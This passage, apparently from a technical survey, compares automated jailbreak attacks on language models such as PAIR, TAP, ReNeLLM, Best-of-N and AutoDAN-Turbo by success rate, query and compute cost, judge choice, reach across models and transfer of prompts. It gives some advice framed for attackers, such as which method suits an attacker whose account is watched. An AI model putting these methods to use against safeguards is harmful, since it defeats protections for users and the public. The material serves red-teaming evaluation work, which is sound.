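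In August 2026, He and colleagues limited each of 11 attacks to 100 target calls per behaviour. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o. Methods that needed an attacker model used Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama Guard 4 was the judge. The table gives averages over the five targets on 200 HarmBench behaviours. The last column is ATC divided by ASR.

| Method | ASR@100 | Average target calls | Target calls per success |
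|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52.3 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 | 74.1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 | 83.0 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | 78.6 |

Best-of-N doesn't use the replies to improve its prompts, yet it beat every method here except ReNeLLM. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed, human-written templates that present the request as a coding task, did better still, with an average success rate of 90.7% using at most eight calls per behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of these templates alone succeeded on 62% of behaviours with one call each.

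The order of the methods depends on the limit. TAP's early lead over Best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B turned into a deficit by 100 calls, and the same reversal appears in the averages over all five targets on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours:

| Method | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
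| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 54.4% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

He and colleagues resampled the behaviours 2,000 times for two of the targets, without rerunning the attacks. The curves kept their general shape, but the intervals for some methods overlapped.

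Methods compared under the same limit can still differ in other ways. Rainbow Teaming's HarmBench average includes a 0.0% on gpt-oss-120b that looks like a failed run, since the same method reached 47% on that model with JailbreakBench. Without that model, Rainbow Teaming would average 82.4% on HarmBench, close to Best-of-N's 83.9% on the same four models.

The choice of attacker model also affects results. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B on JailbreakBench, PAIR rose from 54.4% to 62.6% and Rainbow Teaming fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, which put it behind TAP.

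The choice of judge may affect the measured success rate as much as the number of calls does. In a separate test on the same 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, with GPT-4o as the judge and 20 calls, TAP succeeded on 60% of them against gpt-oss-20b and 31% against gpt-oss-120b. With Llama Guard 4 as the judge and 100 calls, it had reached 56% and 31%. The 80 extra calls should have raised the success rates, so the change of judge probably hid their effect.

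AutoDAN-Turbo's result is also hard to interpret because He and colleagues counted its warm-up toward the limit and allowed four warm-up rounds. Liu and colleagues, who designed the method, allowed up to 150 attempts on each of 50 requests, so the 61.7% describes AutoDAN-Turbo with little stored experience. Any limit per behaviour has this weakness, because it leaves no room for extensive early work that would help with later behaviours.

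### PAIR as one chain of 100 attempts

He and colleagues ran PAIR as a single chain of up to 100 refinements. Its designers recommend many short streams instead, and in the original tests, chains of more than 50 attempts did worse.

The JailbreakBench figures are consistent with a chain that gets stuck. After 10 calls, PAIR had failed on 63.2% of behaviours, and the next 20 calls solved about a tenth of these. Best-of-N had failed on 61.6%, and its next 20 calls solved about a third of them. Part of the gap may instead come from behaviours that PAIR's style of prompt can't solve at any depth. PAIR also kept improving slowly, gaining 6.6 percentage points between calls 50 and 100.

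Restarts would probably have raised PAIR's score at 100 calls, but it is hard to say by how much. PAIR succeeded on only 0.8% of behaviours with its first call, whereas its early attempts had been the most successful in the original tests. Perhaps this version opened with a barely disguised request. If so, every restart would have wasted a call on another weak opening.

The 60.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what linear refinement can do with 100 calls, and some of TAP's lead of nearly ten points may come from PAIR's settings. The comparison at five calls, where TAP also led by 36.4% to 29.8%, is more reliable because a chain of five is closer to PAIR's usual short streams.

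### Fewer target calls, more attacker calls

An attack can make fewer target calls by doing more work before it contacts the target. He et al. measured this by finding the smallest limit on target calls at which each method reached a given ASR, then recording the average number of attacker calls at that limit. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench.

| Method | Target-call limit for 60% | Attacker calls | Target-call limit for 90% | Attacker calls |
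|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |

ReNeLLM needed one target call to reach 60%, while PAIR needed up to 13, but ReNeLLM made more than twice as many attacker calls. No method made the fewest calls of both kinds. The better choice depends on how much the attacker needs to limit each kind. Someone with a capable local model and a closely watched account would choose ReNeLLM.

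ReNeLLM makes many attacker calls because its filter can require several rewrites before each target call. But in another test, with Mistral-7B as the attacker, Llama-3.1-70B as the target and HarmBench behaviours, it made only 3.8 attacker calls before its first target call. The target can't have caused the difference, because it had not yet received anything. Either Mistral's rewrites passed the filter sooner or the HarmBench requests were easier to rewrite. PAIR also needed 3.8 attacker calls to reach 60% in that test, with a limit of seven target calls, so the trade-off had almost disappeared.

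Dropping the filter also reduces the number of attacker calls. ReCode, which has no filter, makes one attacker call for every target call. Across five targets, with a limit of 20 target calls, it averaged 7.0 attacker calls per behaviour. Adding a filter raised this to 19.0.

These attacker-call counts exclude filter and judge calls. TAP and ReNeLLM both call a filter model before they query the target, so the table understates how many model calls they make in total.

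### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They borrow the idea from computer security, where the "work factor" of a system is the computation an attacker needs to break it. Their results, from June 2026, use a standard approximation: passing L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. One step of PAIR then costs

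2 N_T L_T + 2 N_J L_J + 2 N_A L_A

for the target, the judge and the attacker model respectively.

Suppose a target with 7 billion parameters writes 250 tokens, a judge with 8 billion reads 500, and an attacker model with 7 billion reads and writes a total of 500. The three terms are 3.5, 8 and 7 trillion operations (TFLOPs), or 18.5 in total. An attack that only fills in a template has no attacker term, so a step takes 11.5 TFLOPs. GCG, the white-box method, also has no attacker model, but each step here tests 128 altered prompts on the target and computes a gradient, which the researchers count as three more passes. At 100 tokens per pass, that adds about 183 TFLOPs, for a total of about 195.

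Ehghaghi and colleagues ran all three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 HarmBench behaviours, ten random seeds and at most ten steps. The template attack chose at random from eight prewritten templates for disguising the request.

| Attack | Average computation to reach 50% ASR | ASR after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |
| PAIR | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| GCG | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |

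Dividing these totals by the invented figures above for computation per step gives about two steps for each attack. If those text lengths are roughly right, the three methods reached 50% in nearly the same number of steps, and almost all of the 17-fold difference in computation comes from how much each step uses.

The compute totals don't fit the paper's stated text lengths. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's average input as about 2,000 tokens, but one pass of that length through their judge would take 32 TFLOPs, more than the template attack's entire total. An input of about 500 tokens fits better. On the smallest target, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the template attack's total was 8.2 TFLOPs, almost exactly what one judge pass of that length would take. The target itself would account for only about 0.25 TFLOPs. On small targets, then, this measure of the attacker's effort mostly reflects the compute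 used by the evaluators' judge.

The judge's cost is large and the same for every target, which affects comparisons between model sizes. This is part of the reason that, from the 0.5B target to the 7B target, the cost of reaching 50% rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues' conclusion that a larger model gives little protection against templates still seems right, because the template attack's ASR after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%.

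PAIR's figure is probably too low. The judge received the rewritten prompt instead of the original behaviour, so it could not detect when a candidate had drifted from that behaviour. In the paper's example of a successful PAIR attack, the behaviour concerns downloading pirated files without getting caught, but the final prompt asks how to share open-source software, and the reply is an ordinary guide.

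The GCG figure in the table is for a much shorter search than the original, in which Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 altered prompts at each step. By the same formula, that full search on a 7B model would take about 360,000 TFLOPs, roughly 900 times the figure in the table.

The researchers also used computation to compare versions of one model. After an extra round of safety training, Qwen3-4B was harder for PAIR to attack. The ASR after ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, and the computation needed to reach 50% ASR rose from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs. At low budgets, however, the version without the extra training was more robust. For one attack on two models of equal size, computation rises almost in proportion to the number of calls, so the two versions' curves would also cross on a plot of ASR@B.

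### The dispute between the two units

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the hardware and puts very different attacks on one scale. They add that a conversion factor turns FLOPs into energy, time or money, so attacks should rank in the same order on those measures as they do by FLOPs.

That holds only if the same factor applies to every model in the attack. Suppose method A uses 100 TFLOPs on the target and nothing else, while method B uses 20 on the target and 200 on a local attacker model. A uses less computation in total, 100 TFLOPs to B's 220. But if the target's provider charges ten times as much per operation as local hardware costs, A costs as much as 1,000 local TFLOPs and B as much as 400.

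He and colleagues object to counting FLOPs on similar grounds. They argue that target access and computation are not interchangeable, because repeated harmful requests can bring warnings or suspension even when they take little computation. Companies also rarely disclose the size of closed models, so testers can count replies but can only guess at the FLOPs.

Counting calls has the opposite fault, because it treats a short call and a long one as equal. Suppose each attempt adds 400 tokens to PAIR's history. In a chain of 100 attempts that keeps its full history, the attacker model reads about 2 million tokens of history. In 30 streams of three attempts each, it reads 36,000. The long chain uses 11% more attacker calls but involves reading about 55 times as much history.

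The better unit depends on who controls the target. Calls are the natural limit for a closed model behind an interface, where the provider can watch the account. With an open model, an attacker can run a private copy that nobody monitors or restricts, so the main limit is computation. A tester who records calls and tokens separately for each model can report either measure later, which a single total wouldn't allow.

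### Tokens, time and money

Xu and colleagues measured elapsed time and tokens on Llama-3-8B, counting input and output tokens for the target and any attacker models. The last column below shows their token average for each method divided by its ASR on the same model. This calculation assumes that the averages include failed attacks.

| Method | Tokens per behaviour | Seconds per behaviour | ASR | Tokens per success |
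|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 889 | 15 | 57.5% | 1,500 |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 | 66.0% | 8,600 |
| GPTFuzzer | 15,959 | 121 | 23.0% | 69,000 |
| Best-of-N | 28,781 | 127 | 11.0% | 262,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57,205 | 428 | 40.0% | 143,000 |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% | 200,000 |

Best-of-N used less than half as many tokens per behaviour as PAIR, but more per success. AutoDAN-Turbo used fewer tokens than PAIR but took almost four times as long. Xu and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library made it more economical. But their definition of cost covers only the rounds of the attack itself, so it seems to leave out building the library.

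At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, PAIR would cost about 20 cents per success on this model and ReNeLLM less than one cent. Real bills differ because providers usually charge more for output than for input. Prices this low suggest that money seldom stops an attacker, at least for models of this size. CodeAttack appears almost free because none of these measures includes the time people had already spent writing its templates.

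### What JCB's 4.69 queries leave out

Gohil reports that JCB averaged 4.69 queries per successful jailbreak on Llama-2-7B, compared with 88.55 for PAIR and 76.43 for TAP. The JCB figure covers only the behaviours where the attack succeeded.

JCB succeeded on 148 of 400 behaviours (37.0%). Those successes took an average of 4.69 calls each, or about 694 in total, but the program could make up to 4,000 calls. If it used all of them, it made about 27 calls per success (4,000 / 148).

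That is an upper bound, because the program also stops after five hours. Gohil does not report the total number of calls, but the program probably used most of its allowance. JCB picks at random among the unsolved behaviours, so at any moment each of them has had about the same number of calls. If the successes came at an even rate, the behaviours that were never solved received about twice as many calls as the solved ones, or 9.4 each. The 252 failures then add about 2,360 calls, which brings the total to roughly 3,060, or 21 per success. The estimate would be higher if more of the successes came early in the run, and lower if more came late.

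An average query count taken only over successes can fall even as an attack succeeds less often. On Llama-2-70B, JCB's reported average fell to 2.10 queries while its ASR fell to 12.7%, or about 51 behaviours. The upper bound for that run is 78 calls per success. The larger model is slower, so the five-hour limit may have ended the run before any behaviour had received many calls.

Another problem is that Gohil took the PAIR and TAP figures from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of rerunning the methods. JCB may still be the most efficient of the three on this model, but the comparison doesn't establish the 94% average saving that Gohil reports across five Llama models.

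### When a strategy library pays for itself

A method with a large warm-up has a fixed cost F and a further cost v for each behaviour. Over n behaviours, the total cost per behaviour is

F/n + v

If another method has no warm-up and costs u per behaviour, the two break even at

n = F / (u − v)

Gohil puts the maximum for AutoDAN-Turbo at 360,000 queries for one target model. In the same paper, AutoDAN-Turbo averages 8.51 queries per behaviour over five Llama models, and PAIR averages 63.62. If the full 360,000 queries are counted as a fixed overhead, AutoDAN-Turbo uses fewer queries in total than PAIR only after about 6,500 behaviours (360,000 / (63.62 − 8.51)). On the 400 behaviours of HarmBench, it would use about 909 queries per behaviour (360,000 / 400 + 8.51), over 14 times as many as PAIR.

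The fixed cost in this calculation is too high. Its ceiling of 400 behaviours × 150 attempts × 6 rounds includes AutoDAN-Turbo's five learning rounds and its one test round, but the test round's 60,000 calls belong in v. The calculation also seems to omit the warm-up on 50 other requests, which could take another 7,500 calls. Correcting both gives a maximum of 307,500 calls and moves the break-even point to about 5,600 behaviours. The actual number of calls is lower still, because the program stops working on a request once an attempt scores high enough.

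The savings are even less certain because the figures of 8.51 and 63.62 calls appear to leave out failures, as JCB's does. On the same five models, Liu and colleagues measured average success rates of 47.6% for this version of AutoDAN-Turbo and 15.4% for PAIR. If every failed search took 150 calls, AutoDAN-Turbo would have used about 174 calls per success and PAIR about 885. The library would save about 710 calls per success instead of 55, and would offset even the full 360,000 calls after about 500 successes. The 150-call assumption is a guess for PAIR, but including failures could move the break-even point by a factor of ten.

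For a small job, the warm-up takes too many queries to be worthwhile. With 4,000 queries in total, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 9.4% on the five Llama models and JCB averaged 26.7%. AutoDAN-Turbo might not have finished its warm-up by then. A tester who attacks a few hundred behaviours once is better off with a method that needs little preparation. For a developer who tests thousands of requests, a library could save more queries than it takes to build, especially if it stays useful when the target model changes.

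## Which models and behaviours each family reaches

Cost measures how much work a success takes. Reach is about where the successes occur. An attack's reach at a budget of B target calls is the set

R_B = {(m, x): the attack succeeds on behaviour x against model m within B calls}

An attack's average success rate gives the share of tested model-behaviour pairs on which it succeeds, but not which pairs those are. Two attacks that each average 50% may succeed on the same pairs, so running both gains nothing, or on opposite halves, so together they cover every pair. Most papers publish a success rate for each model but not which behaviours the attack elicited, so reach is usually known only roughly.

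### Equal averages, opposite results

In August 2026, He and colleagues tested several attacks on three newer closed models. They used 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, with at most 20 calls to the target model for each behaviour and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35.3% |
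| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% | 18.3% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% |

TAP and ReNeLLM have almost the same average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like the most robust of the three models under TAP and the least robust under ReNeLLM. A tester who ran only Best-of-N might conclude that all three were fairly safe.

A low success rate may only mean that the attack suits the model badly, so the highest rate any method achieves is a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is. In this table those bounds are 50%, 54% and 43%, which are much closer together than the models' rates under TAP or ReNeLLM alone. ReCode, the composed attack from the same paper, achieved much higher rates on two of the models, reaching 85% on GPT-5 and 80% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

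Given these rates, TAP and ReNeLLM together must solve between 50% of behaviours on GPT-5, if ReNeLLM solves only those that TAP also solves, and 81%, if they have none in common. Averaged over the three models, the range is 49% to 70%. Running both could take up to 40 calls per behaviour, so some of the gain over 35% might come from the extra calls.

Prompt refinement can work well against Gemini models, despite TAP's 12%. *aiXamine* (2026) gives models robustness scores out of 100, where higher means safer. Against PAIR, the method most similar to TAP, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 scored only 20, though the model versions and test conditions differ from those of He and colleagues. Gemini 3 scored at least 95, to the nearest point, on both of the benchmark's other jailbreak tests, so a tester who left out PAIR would have missed this weakness.

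### No method leads everywhere

Nafi and colleagues' tests of LASH allow a comparison by target and by category of harm. The table shows results for the four black-box baselines on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, scored by a language-model judge. FlipAttack reorders the text of the request in a fixed way and does no searching. The other three could make up to 160 calls to the target.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | FlipAttack |
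|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 31% | 7% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 68% | 50% | 51% |
| Vicuna-7B | 49% | 17% | 38% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 51% | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 53% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1% | 24% | 12% | 10% |

TAP is best on three targets, and each of the other methods is best on one. TAP also leads in five of the ten harm categories: privacy, fraud, expert advice, disinformation and harassment. FlipAttack leads in malware, economic harm and sexual content, and AutoDAN-Turbo leads in physical harm. These two tie for the lead in government decision-making, and PAIR leads in no category.

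That gives TAP eight wins out of 16. The paper's text has the same count, although a table caption puts the maximum at seven. Neither count means much, because the six targets and the ten categories are two ways of dividing the same 600 results. Some wins are also tiny. TAP leads in fraud, and AutoDAN-Turbo in physical harm, by one case out of 60.

Other differences between categories are too large to dismiss. TAP succeeded in 60% of privacy cases but only 18% of physical-harm cases and 15% of sexual-content cases. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded in 35% of the physical-harm cases and LASH in 52%, so a tester who used only TAP might wrongly think that these models had learned to refuse such requests.

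Xu and colleagues tested more models but did not include TAP among the attacks. Of the five black-box methods that earlier sections describe in most detail (PAIR, Best-of-N, GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM), ReNeLLM did best on five of the ten target models, GPTFuzzer on four and PAIR on one. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 88.5% of behaviours against DeepSeek-V3 but only 1% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where ReNeLLM succeeded on 79.5%.

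The pattern also holds for attacks outside the four families. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), TAP reached 36% on GPT-4o and 17% on Claude Sonnet 4, while an attack that the paper lists among transferable white-box methods reached 9% on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude Sonnet 4.

### How the judge changes the order

Nafi and colleagues also scored their results by refusal phrases alone. Their language-model judge assessed only the replies that passed this check, so comparing the two scores shows how much of each method's apparent success the judge confirmed.

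| Method | No refusal phrase | Language-model judge | Share accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 66.8% | 38.8% | 58% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 34.8% | 56% |
| PAIR | 52.0% | 27.5% | 53% |
| TAP | 47.0% | 40.7% | 87% |

Switching from refusal-phrase matching to the second judge moves TAP from last place to first among the four methods. FlipAttack leads on four of the six targets under phrase matching but keeps its lead on only one after the switch. TAP beats FlipAttack by only 11 cases out of 600 under the second judge, so it is safer to conclude that phrase matching underestimates TAP than that TAP is the best of the four.

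It isn't clear why so many of TAP's replies that passed the phrase check also passed the second check. FlipAttack never checks whether a reply is useful, which would explain why it lost replies at the second check, but PAIR does check and lost even more. TAP's off-topic filter may explain the difference, since a harmless reply to a prompt that has drifted off topic would pass the phrase check and fail the second one.

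Nguyen and colleagues found equally large changes among eight attacks on three small open models. PAIR, limited to nine target calls, ranked second by refusal phrases (91.3%) and by a fine-tuned classifier (46.0%), but sixth when a language model applied the StrongREJECT rubric (20.7%). PAP, which rewrites requests with persuasion techniques, rose from seventh by refusal phrases to first under the rubric. On Vicuna, the rubric judge counted more successes for PAP than phrase matching did (50 out of 50, against 46). A reply can contain a refusal phrase and still give the attacker what they asked for, so phrase matching isn't always the more lenient test.

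TAP and ReNeLLM have equal averages on the three newer models, but they differ under another measure. He and colleagues scored one reply per behaviour with the StrongREJECT rubric, using the first successful reply or, if the attack failed, the last one. TAP averaged 0.427 and ReNeLLM 0.329. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP scored 0.584 although it had succeeded on only 43% of behaviours. A reply can score at most 1, so the failures must have averaged at least (0.584 − 0.43) / 0.57, or 0.27. Evidently, some attacks that the main judge rejected had drawn out partly useful answers.

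Judges differ most in how many real jailbreaks they miss. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested several on 596 human-labelled replies. HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the real jailbreaks, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding harmless framing around a harmful reply, with the harmful part unchanged, reversed the language models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. If the same happens in ordinary tests, these judges will undercount successful attacks that make the target present its answer as fiction or add a disclaimer. This would change the attacks' ranking as well as their scores.

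The ranking of target models may be less sensitive to the choice of judge than absolute success rates are. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared phrase matching with a GPT-4o-mini judge on 79 models. The two methods gave different absolute success rates but similar rankings (rank correlation 0.87). This would make sense if judging errors depend mainly on the style of reply an attack produces, because every model in such a comparison faces the same attacks.

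The choice of judge can change which model appears easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

### A concentration index across models

Xu and colleagues introduced a measure of how evenly an attack's success is spread over target models, which they call the concentration index per attack (CIPA). It adapts an index that economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If an attack has success rates α_1 to α_N on N models, then

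CIPA = Σ (α_i / Σ α_j)²

If an attack succeeds on 80% of behaviours against one model and 20% against another, the first model accounts for 0.8 of the total and the second for 0.2, so the index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Success rates of 100% and 0% would give 1, the maximum. Equal rates would give 0.5, the minimum for two models, whether both were 50% or 5%, because the index does not measure how strong the attack is.

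With ten models, the minimum is 0.1. The table gives results for all 13 attacks, including several outside the four families. Its last two columns concern stability, explained below.

| Attack | How it works | Average ASR | CIPA | Stability score | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | rewriting and a scenario | 66.6% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 12 of 12 |
| ActorBreaker | conversation over several turns | 61.4% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 4 |
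| LLM-Adaptive | search using token probabilities | 57.7% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1 |
| CodeAttack | fixed code templates | 54.6% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 2 |
| GPTFuzzer | shared pool of templates | 52.2% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 7 |
| PAIR | linear refinement | 50.2% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 9 |
| PAP | persuasive rewriting | 48.6% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 6 |
| FlipAttack | reordered text | 41.5% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | strategy library | 40.2% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3 |
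| MultiJail | translation | 29.7% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 5 |
| CipherChat | ciphers | 27.4% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 8 |
| DrAttack | splitting up the request | 25.6% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Best-of-N | random character changes | 18.1% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 5 |

Dividing 1 by the index gives a more interpretable figure, the number of equally vulnerable models that would produce the same value. For LLM-Adaptive this is about six, which fits the data well, since the attack reached at least 91% on six models and at most 5% on the other four. Best-of-N has the same index even though it was weak on every model, because it was weaker on some than on others.

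The index can also stay low when an attack fails completely on one model. An attack that worked equally well on nine models and never on the tenth would score 1/9, or 0.11, the same as the best attacks in the table. ReNeLLM scored 0% on one model, Qwen2.5-Max, yet its index equals that of PAIR, whose success rate never fell below 14%. A tester who wants to know whether an attack fails on some models should also check its lowest success rate.

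The index differs little between the families of automated methods. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo both score 0.12, so reusing strategies from one behaviour to the next didn't make success noticeably more or less concentrated on particular models. The averages depend heavily on the test conditions. Best-of-N reached 18.1% here and 81.3% in the tests by He and colleagues, which used different targets, a different judge and 100 calls.

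### Unstable attacks may reach further

An attack's success can also vary from one run to the next on the same request. Xu and colleagues took 12 questions, generated ten prompts for each with every attack, and measured the spread of the results. They define stability as the standard deviation of success rates across different requests, but the published table has a separate value for each question, and these values mostly match the spread of ten yes-or-no results:

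β = √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the ten prompts that succeeded. If two or eight prompts succeed, β is 0.40. If five succeed, it is 0.50, the maximum.

On this reading of the table, β is 0 both when all ten prompts succeed and when all ten fail, so a low score can reflect consistent failure as well as the reliable effectiveness that Xu and colleagues describe. Best-of-N counts as more stable than PAIR because its score is lower, but it had the lowest average success rate of all 13 attacks, so at least some of its stability probably comes from consistent failure.

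A score above 0 is more informative because it means the attack both succeeded and failed at least once. ReNeLLM, the least stable attack, had mixed results on all 12 questions, so it can reach all of them. PAIR can reach at least nine. AutoDAN-Turbo had mixed results on only three. On each of the other nine, it either always succeeded or always failed, and the score is 0 in both cases.

For a tester, instability is a reason to run an attack more than once, just as it pays to restart a PAIR stream.

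### Results on models released since mid-2026

A few published results cover recent models. In October 2026, *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran 47 published attacks, each in a standard configuration, on 50 AdvBench requests. The tests covered all four families of methods, and the four target models included GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Target | PAIR (linear) | TAP (tree) | AutoDAN-Turbo (cross-behaviour) | LASH (modular) |
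|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 14% | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 16% | 8% | 10% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 12% | 4% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48% | 96% | 34% | 86% |

LASH did best on three targets and TAP on the fourth. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the four methods had three, seven, three and eight successes, so their ranking there could be due to chance. LASH had looked strong on almost every model before that test, and it still reached 80% on Gemini 3.8 Flash with a different set of 50 requests.

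Some of the low figures may reflect how the attacks were set up. ReNeLLM scored 0% on gpt-oss-120b in these tests, whereas He and colleagues measured 83% on the same model with 20 calls. The requests and judges differed, but the gap is very large for those differences alone to explain.

The results of Ma and colleagues' system, RedDarwin, are another reason not to take the low rates as evidence of safety. RedDarwin is a modular attack in which an AI agent selects, rewrites and combines the 47 methods as pieces of code, and keeps new versions that work better. With at most ten calls to the target model per request, it succeeded on all 50 StrongREJECT requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 46 against Claude Sonnet 5 and 40 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ma and colleagues caution that the GPT-5.6 models may share weaknesses, since they used GPT-5.6 Luna to develop the attacks.

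Part of this comes from the stored attacks rather than the agent's own ability. On 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same agent succeeded on 5 without stored attacks, 10 with the original 47, and 15 when it could also use the improved versions.

Claude Haiku 5.5, which Tan and colleagues tested in the same month, also resisted the older methods. TAP was the most successful of them, but raising its limit from 10 calls to 40 only increased its success rate from 15% to 25%. The choice of judge matters here too, because PAIR's replies scored slightly higher than TAP's on the StrongREJECT scale (0.222 to 0.207).

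As of early December 2026, no research papers appear to include results for any of the four families of methods on the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models, though the developers may have run their own tests. The older results are a poor basis for predicting how these models would perform, because TAP's success rate ranges from 8% to 96% even among the recent models in these two studies.

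## What can be reused on new requests and new models

Running a new search against every model takes many target calls, so attackers and evaluators have reason to reuse what worked before. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model or behaviour other than the one it was developed on. How well it transfers depends on what the attacker reuses and on the new model or behaviour.

### Four kinds of material and three directions

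| Material | Use on a new request | Use on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished prompt | none, because it contains the old request | send it again unchanged |
| Template | insert the new request | insert the request as before |
| Described strategy | an attacker model writes a new prompt from it | the same |
| Controller's learned preferences | try the modules in the learned order | the same, if the new model has similar weaknesses |

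A trained attacker model, which holds its strategies in its weights, belongs with described strategies.

An attack can transfer to a new behaviour, a new model or a later version of the same model. Later versions need separate treatment because the developer may have trained them on the prompts that used to work. Some tests change two of these at once. Qi and colleagues, for example, learned MAJIC's preferences on one model with StrongREJECT requests, then used them on other models with HarmBench requests. If such a test fails, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure.

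### The transfer ratio

Xu and colleagues compare an attack's success rate η on a new model with its success rate α on the original:

γ = η / α

If a set of prompts succeeds 60% of the time on the original model and 45% on the new one, the transfer ratio γ is 0.75. A ratio above 1 may mean only that the new model is easier to jailbreak.

Xu and colleagues generated prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then sent them to Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The last column below is the average success on the new models divided by the average on the original four in the paper's main tests.

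| Method | Success on new models | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 32.3% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.0% | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.8% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Best-of-N | 4.1% | 0.42 | 0.22 |

PAIR's average success rate fell from 39% on the original models to 28% on new ones, even though its average ratio of new to original success was 1.34. The likely reason is that PAIR succeeded on only 14% of behaviours against Claude. If the prompts written for Claude worked 28% of the time on other models, their ratio would be 2, which would raise the average. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts written for a cautious model can fail there and still work on a weaker one.

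### Unchanged prompts and the selection effect

Gohil took the JCB prompts that had succeeded on Llama-2-7B and sent them unchanged to 11 other models. On average, 54.7% of them worked. The rate was 83.1% on Mistral-7B but only 29.7% on Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family, and 17.6% on GPT-4o.

These percentages are based only on prompts that had already succeeded once. JCB failed on 63% of the behaviours against Llama-2-7B, so it had no prompts to transfer for those. The table shows how many of the 400 HarmBench behaviours the transferred prompts elicited from GPT-4o.

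| Where JCB found the prompts | Successful prompts | Share that worked on GPT-4o | Behaviours solved on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 148 | 17.6% | 26 (6.5%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 114 | 29.8% | 34 (8.5%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 281 | 12.5% | 35 (8.8%) |
| GPT-4o itself | 169 | – | 169 (42.25%) |

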